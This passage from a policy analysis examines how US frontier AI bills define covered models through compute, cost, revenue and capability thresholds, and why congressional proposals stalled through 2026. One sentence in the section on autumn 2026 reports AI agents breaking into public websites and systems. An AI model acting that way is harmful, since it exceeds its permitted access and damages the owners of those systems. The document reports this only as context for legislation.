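Compute does well on most of these and badly on flexibility. Arnold and Bernardo also think it tracks risk less closely than a capability test would. They still preferred compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They thought this remained true after models began to reason at length before answering, because a model with more training compute tends to do better for any given amount of computation spent on an answer.

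#### Training cost

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold lets companies train larger models without being covered. At Jack Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of an operation halves, the same money buys 2.9 × 10^26. The rising limit protects small developers, but it can also leave a dangerous model outside the law.

Cost is hard to measure. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. Clark's estimate exceeded $100 million only with an allowance for failed runs, so whether a model meets a threshold of that size could depend on whether failed runs count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two published sets of guidelines for this kind of accounting, one of them from a group representing large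 technology companies. A law can settle some of these questions itself. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, valued computing at average cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips could not claim that a run had cost it almost nothing.

#### Revenue and development spending

Companies already calculate their revenue and can roughly predict it before they train a model, but it has almost nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. A well-funded laboratory may train a very capable model before it sells anything, and a supermarket chain with billions in sales may train none. A revenue threshold is therefore useful only for exempting small companies from a law that identifies risky models by other means.

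Development spending is a more relevant measure, since it reflects the resources a company puts into AI. It also covers work that isn't counted in any single model's training compute, such as failed experiments and software that lets several models work together. The Center for AI Policy had made a similar change in 2025, when it exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training.

#### Capability tests

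Capability tests come closest to measuring risk. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She cites European Union law, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

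That kind of comparison updates automatically, but it can exclude models that are still dangerous. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. A fixed test of that ability would avoid this problem. Neither test can be applied before a model is trained, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that many alternatives to compute can be applied only after deployment, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

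#### Combinations

When a law combines several tests, its reach depends on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered a model if it either used more than 10^26 operations in training or could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version covered a model only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded large models once their training costs fell below that amount.

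The EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, but its developer can try to show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. This approach addresses errors in both directions, though it gives companies less certainty than a compute threshold alone. Arnold and Bernardo similarly recommend combining compute with capability evaluations.

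### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by its developer.

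To count as a "frontier developer" under the draft, a company needed both a qualifying model and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A "large" one needed more than $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the revenue requirement for ordinary frontier developers as a departure from the state laws that the draft otherwise followed closely. This requirement left a serious gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

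Frontier developers would publish a report on each new model by the time they released it. Large ones would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by CAISI, to check the plan and whether they follow it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but no procedure for changing the thresholds.

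The draft also covered workforce training, fraud and several other subjects. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) called the draft's release a major step on a difficult path, and reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

### The FRONTIER Act's three groups of developers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The bill kept one part of the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported, and left out the rest, including whistleblower protections.

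The compute threshold is still 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill's July 22 text prints it as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure. Anyone who trains or starts training a model above the threshold is now a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. Two financial tests determine whether the developer has further duties.

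| Developer | Test | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use |
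| Very large frontier | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

These tiers classify companies rather than amounts of compute. A company with no model trained with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the bill, however much it earns or spends. Above that threshold, training a model with 10^28 operations instead of 2 × 10^26 does not by itself increase the company's duties.

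A laboratory might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spend $4 billion a year on AI and sell nothing. The June draft would not have treated it as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act does, so the laboratory would have to report incidents such as the theft of its weights or a loss of control. But it would not become a large developer until it had enough revenue, even though its spending over 36 months, $12 billion, is above the highest threshold. The sponsors could have made it a large developer by requiring either enough revenue or enough spending, instead of both.

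A company with $2 billion in annual revenue and the same spending would be a very large developer, because its three-year totals are $6 billion and $12 billion. A start-up that spends $208 million on one such model and little on anything else would stay in the lowest group.

#### How the bill counts spending

"AI-related development expenditures" are amounts a company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI. They count regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts or tax returns, so it cannot stay below $1 billion by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. The definition includes salaries and the cost of failed experiments, and the spending need not relate to a frontier model.

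The list does not include running a finished model for customers. A company that uses the same data centre for training and for customers would therefore have to divide the cost between them, and the bill gives no method for doing so. Security and evaluation count, so a company close to a threshold could cross it by spending more on safety. This flaw is minor at $10 billion, but the sponsors could easily have avoided it by leaving those two items out.

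The definition of an affiliate is a larger problem. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, but defines an affiliate as an entity connected to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly, so a rich company could argue that only its AI subsidiary's revenue should count. The sponsors presumably meant to include direct ownership, as most such definitions do.

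### What the licensed assessors would do

Large developers would need an audit of whether they followed their own risk framework. A company could pass by carefully following a poor framework, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for what it contains. Very large developers would also need an assessor to judge whether their framework and other safeguards were good enough. The June draft required this assessment of any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the new bill applies it to fewer developers.

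The government would license the assessors, not the AI models. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing whether safeguards were adequate. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for frontier AI, partly because it does not fix technical standards in law.

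The assessor would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the proposed corrections were enough. A bad report would not prevent the company from releasing a model.

Under the bill's unusual standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An assessor would have to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model as well as its dangers, and a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. S. 5616 had a narrower test of whether a developer had sufficient safeguards against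 its model helping with weapons.

The duty to hire an assessor would begin no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act authorises no funding for the officials who would review licence applications.

### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to every frontier developer, so compute alone determines which developers it covers. Neither Senate bill would let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

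A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. The bill's definition of "imminent" risk includes any catastrophic risk that is already present, and a court might have to decide how much this standard adds to an ordinary finding of material risk.

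Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the outputs of the restricted one. This would close the distillation gap in S. 5616, because the order would cover even a small model trained with 10^24 operations. It would still not cover an efficient model that a developer had built independently with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### State laws and current status

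The June draft would have preempted state laws that specifically targeted AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws to AI companies.

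The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force. Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at frontier safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to displace them. The clause refers to any AI model, so preemption would also apply to developers of models below 10^26, and a state could not require safety audits of an efficient model that the federal bill did not cover.

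Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that he had supported the June draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill, and that comments from researchers and advocates had helped them do so. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It was still pending in Energy and Commerce in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Like S. 2938, it will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

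## Why did none of the proposals advance?

Neither of the two Senate bills with a threshold of 10^26 operations has received a committee vote. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action on S. 5616, the Romney group's Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, after its introduction. S. 2938, from Hawley and Blumenthal, has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. The two Senate frameworks were only outlines, the Center for AI Policy apparently never found a sponsor for its drafts, and the Gladstone and ControlAI plans did not become bills either. S. 3312 got furthest, since the Commerce Committee reported it in December 2024, but it had no compute threshold.

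No senator had to vote against S. 5616 or S. 2938 or give a reason for ignoring them, so there is little evidence of why they did not advance. Most explanations therefore rely on what party leaders said about AI regulation in general and how they treated similar bills.

### Lack of time

Romney and his colleagues introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, with 15 days left in that Congress. In that time, which included Christmas, a committee would have had to approve the bill and both chambers would have had to pass it. That was practically impossible for a contested bill, so the lack of time alone explains why S. 5616 died when it did.

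It is unclear why the sponsors waited so long to introduce the bill. They had published their framework in April and collected comments until mid-May, which left them seven months to draft a bill of moderate length. Senators sometimes introduce a bill at the end of a Congress to put a finished text on record for the next one, and that may have been the plan here. Romney retired on January 3, 2025. The other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, but nobody appears to have reintroduced the bill.

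Jerry Moran was the only Republican among those four, and his party now controlled the Senate and the White House. Within three weeks, President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied the bill's threshold. Romney's departure and the change of president probably discouraged the four, though this is an inference.

Hawley and Blumenthal had plenty of time. They introduced S. 2938 with 15 months left in the current Congress.

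### Most AI bills fail

The failure of two bills is almost no evidence that Congress objects to compute thresholds in particular, because only 1 to 2 per cent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. If the rate is 2 per cent and the fates of the two bills are independent, the chance that both will fail is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96 per cent. The lack of a committee vote is not very surprising either. If one bill in ten gets out of committee, the chance that neither bill will is 81 per cent.

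Congress introduces many AI bills, but few advance further than these proposals did. Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2023, up from 88 the year before. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of bills in both chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

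Bills with much lighter requirements, and no licence or compute threshold, also failed in the 118th Congress. These included S. 3312 and the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards. Large AI companies supported giving the institute a legal basis. The act's lead sponsor, Maria Cantwell of Washington, chaired the Commerce Committee, which approved it in July 2024, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate.

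Congress can pass an AI bill that has enough support. In May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had passed it 409 to 2. Its lead Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who later negotiated over frontier AI without reaching agreement. The Act addressed a harm voters could easily recognise, required nothing of companies for training large models, and had the president's support. The low success rate of bills does not explain which ones fail, but the differences between this Act and S. 2938 suggest some explanations.

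### Senate leaders

In 2023 and 2024, the most promising route to a frontier AI law was a bipartisan working group led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. The group held closed forums with experts and published a roadmap on May 15, 2024, a month after receiving the Romney group's framework.

The roadmap asked committees to consider rules based on what AI models could do, and encouraged them to look for proxy metrics where tests could not measure this directly. Training compute is one such proxy, so the roadmap left room for a compute threshold without proposing one. It was much more specific about funding, calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI.

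The group had formed partly because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, but its roadmap returned the job of designing the rules to the committees. The Future of Life Institute warned that this could delay legislation until it was too late, especially as the November election might change both priorities and personnel, which it did. The roadmap did not reject the Romney group's approach, but it helps explain why the majority leader backed no frontier AI bill in 2024.

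Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. John Thune became majority leader, and Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee, which let him decide whether the committee would vote on S. 2938. Cruz had attacked Executive Order 14110 in 2024. On September 10, 2025, less than three weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations.

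A year later, Cruz gave his clearest reasons for opposing a frontier AI bill when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass one by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

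Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a committee vote or a long debate, but a single senator can stop it. Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

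Cruz would probably object to S. 2938 on the same grounds, because it would let the Energy Department demand any materials it needed for its testing programme and would not displace state laws. This is an inference from his treatment of another bill, since he does not appear to have explained publicly why his committee has not taken up S. 2938.

His opposition cannot be the whole explanation, since Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were working on their own frontier AI bill. Roll Call reported that it built on S. 3312, which Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024. By mid-September 2026, the senators had not released a text. Strong support from the majority leader and the committee chair had not been enough to get the bill even as far as S. 2938.

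### The president's position

Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. When the president is clearly opposed, leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill that divides their own party.

From 2025, Trump's policy was to remove restrictions on AI companies. In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for an end to "red tape and onerous regulation" (*Toward a Federal Framework*, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026). In December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light federal law that would preempt state legislation.

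The discussion changed briefly in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which future models with serious security implications would have to be "proven safe" before release. This requirement would have been close to the pre-deployment review in S. 5616. But the order Trump issued in June made the review voluntary.

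The executive branch was also doing some of what the Senate bills proposed. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. On June 12, the government used export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These steps let opponents of legislation argue that the president already had the powers he needed. Trump argued this himself in September, writing that the government had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. However, the testing agreements can't replace a legal duty, because a company can decline to renew them.

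Presidential opposition explains the lack of progress in 2025 and 2026 fairly well, but not the lack of progress before that. President Biden was in office when Schumer's group published its roadmap and when S. 5616 died. His own executive order used the 10^26 threshold, but having a sympathetic president was not enough to get a licensing bill drafted in time.

### The fight over state laws

Congress's most important AI vote of 2025 was on whether states could regulate AI. On May 22, the House passed a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws.

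Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority through reconciliation. Reconciliation is limited to provisions that affect the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and artists' rights, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted for the amendment after the deal collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

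The 99 senators agreed that this bill should not block state laws without offering a federal standard in return. Some opposed all AI moratoriums, some disliked the link to broadband funding, and some were voting to remove a provision that had already lost. The vote was not on a licence or a compute threshold, so it does not show near-unanimous support for AI regulation.

The moratorium could not have drawn the Commerce Committee's attention away from S. 2938 that summer, because Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill almost three months later. The dispute continued into late 2025, when Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. The December executive order followed.

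Outside the budget process, preemption would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would need some Democratic votes. Roll Call reported that Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted "strong federal standards" and independent testing, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz wanted preemption but worried about giving an agency too much power. The two sides could have traded preemption for stronger standards, but each could also block the other.

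This conflict did affect later frontier AI bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. Roll Call reported that preemption had made the House's Obernolte–Trahan bill unpopular with some Democrats and some AI safety advocates. A simple testing bill like S. 2938 avoids that objection but offers nothing to members who mainly want to stop state regulation.

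### Companies, investors and open-source developers

The AI industry's position on licensing changed between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. Two years later, at a Commerce Committee hearing that Cruz chaired, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". IBM opposed licensing throughout.

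Investors who opposed regulation also organised politically. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for a single national AI policy, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. The fund started after S. 5616 died, so it could not have contributed to that bill's failure. It shows that opponents of AI regulation had the means to influence Congress in 2026, but not that they stopped S. 2938.

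Lobbying records would not settle this either, because federal disclosure forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists worked on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican about to leave the House, said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". He was speaking generally about technology companies and did not identify a bill they had blocked.

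The industry was not united either. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, September 2026) reported that companies' increasingly urgent warnings were meeting resistance from politicians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would campaign for strong state and federal rules, while Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that companies "can self-police".

#### Licensing and compute are separate complaints

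Critics of these bills often objected both to the requirements, such as obtaining a licence or waiting for a review, and to the use of training compute, which they considered a poor way to choose which developers had to meet them.

Some critics objected to needing a licence at all, however accurately the law identified risky models. IBM, Altman on his 2025 view, and anyone who considered the licence a prior restraint on speech would still object if Congress kept the licence but replaced the 10^26 threshold with a perfect test of dangerous capability. Their objections would mostly disappear if Congress kept the threshold and required companies only to publish a safety plan, though critics who thought small models could be just as dangerous would still object to the threshold.

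Open-source developers had concerns about both the duties and the compute thresholds. They objected to the duties because licence conditions would be difficult to meet for a model with public weights. A high threshold helped most of these developers, since it left their models out. Their main complaint about compute thresholds was that they would cover more open models as training runs grew.

Opponents of S. 2938 objected to the duties it would impose, though the bill does not require a licence. They argued that it would amount to a veto over new models and impose costs on American companies competing with China. Objections to the 10^26 threshold played little part in the debate over either Senate bill.

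### What state laws show

California and New York tested similar ideas. Three state bills used the same 10^26 threshold as the Senate bills, with different results.

| Bill | Test for coverage | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Follow a safety plan; be able to shut the model down; obtain outside audits; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
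| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations, with a further test of company size | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |

Governor Gavin Newsom cited the choice of threshold as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later, he nevertheless signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold.

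The duties changed much more between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for preventing serious harm, while SB 53 relied mainly on disclosure. Large technology companies and investors campaigned against SB 1047. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, because developers could be held responsible for what other people did with them. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law.

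New York's legislators removed a requirement for third-party evaluation after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. But in 2026 Illinois approved a law that requires third-party evaluations, so states may accept stronger duties as these laws become familiar.

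This comparison is good evidence that a 10^26 threshold does not by itself stop a bill from passing. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because none of the three bills required a licence. SB 1047 combined several demanding duties, so its veto does not show which one was decisive, or whether the governor would have accepted a licensing requirement on its own.

The result is also hard to apply to Congress. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states, and neither state's senate has the US Senate's 60-vote requirement. State legislators could argue that they were acting because Congress had not. A federal bill has to win votes from both parties and, since 2025, the signature of a president who opposes most AI regulation.

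Heavy duties were probably not the only obstacle in Congress, because federal transparency bills similar to SB 53 have not moved quickly either. H.R. 8094, a disclosure bill that includes a 10^26 test, has been in committee since March 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which would impose more than disclosure, has not reached the House floor. Congress may still pass something like them, but so far reducing the duties has worked only at the state level, which suggests an obstacle specific to federal politics.

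### Did the alarm of autumn 2026 move a bill?

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. AI agents had also recently broken into public websites and systems. Solender noted that Congress most often cooperates across party lines after a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The warnings and break-ins were therefore a useful test of whether a lack of urgency had been holding AI bills back.

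The warnings spurred the Senate negotiations. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report, said senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have allowed the government to block unsafe models, a power similar to the one in S. 5616. The Republican leader and a senior Democrat were discussing it, which put it in a much stronger position than Romney's group had ever been in.

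However, the talks were already in trouble. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, though it called the bill the most likely route to action that year. By September 16, the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Several Republicans said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch the day before.

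Trump called the fear that AI would take over the world a "hoax". Johnson argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China, although neither Senate bill with a compute threshold would have imposed a moratorium. Tillis disagreed with Trump's description but wanted regulation to start with the industry, and suggested that Congress could later put some of the industry's standards into law.

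Two senators tried to bypass the committees by requesting unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the request for his AI Emergency Button Act, and the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that it failed. Warner's request failed on September 29 when Cruz objected. These failures do not show how many senators would have supported either bill in an ordinary vote.

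On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress. He and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election.

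Also on September 29, Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Roll Call, it made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and included a statement that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time". Johnson promoted the companies' internal controls and outside reviews and did not commit the House to any legislation. The agreement gave leaders a safety measure to cite without holding a vote, though it is impossible to know whether they would have acted if the companies had refused to sign.

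Congress did make progress on one AI-related subject that month. On September 16, the House passed a bill that would require state utility regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Higher electricity bills affect voters directly, and almost nobody has a strong reason to object to requiring regulators to consider a standard.

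In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. A lack of public support therefore cannot explain the inaction, but people can support "guardrails" without agreeing on a licence, a testing programme or a compute threshold. Senators could not agree on a bill either, although Warner said that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act.

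In November, after the election, Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus is an informal group of members and cannot amend or report a bill. By December 5, the alarm had led to new bills, letters, negotiations and a caucus, but no committee vote on S. 2938 had been reported and there was still no frontier AI safety law.

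### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The answer differs between the two Senate bills. The explanations appear here in order of the strength of the evidence for them.

| Explanation | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Enough by itself to explain the bill's death | Does not apply | Dates of introduction and of the end of each Congress |
| Opposition from the president and Republican leaders | May explain why nobody revived the bill in 2025 | Probably the main obstacle | Public statements and Cruz's objection to a similar bill; the link to S. 2938 is an inference |
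| Disagreement over state laws and federal power | No evidence that it mattered | Probably made a compromise harder | Statements about other bills; the effect on S. 2938 is an inference |
| Objections to licences or to government control over releases | May have persuaded the sponsors to drop the licence | Possible, although the bill has no licence | Stated objections and the state comparison; the effect on Congress is an inference |
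| Industry lobbying | No direct evidence | Possible | Known spending and general claims of influence; an inference |
| Objections to the compute threshold | Little evidence | Little evidence | States passed laws with the same threshold |

The table omits the low success rate of bills in general because that rate is the combined result of time limits, leaders' priorities and disagreements across thousands of bills, rather than a competing cause. It matters here mainly as a reason not to read too much into two failures.

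The next Congress will help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump will still be president and most Senate bills will still need 60 votes. If new committee chairs quickly approve a testing bill and it then stalls on the Senate floor or is vetoed, Cruz's control of the committee was only the first obstacle. If the bill stalls in a Democratic-led committee too, the disagreement over what it should require was probably deeper than Republican leaders' positions suggest.
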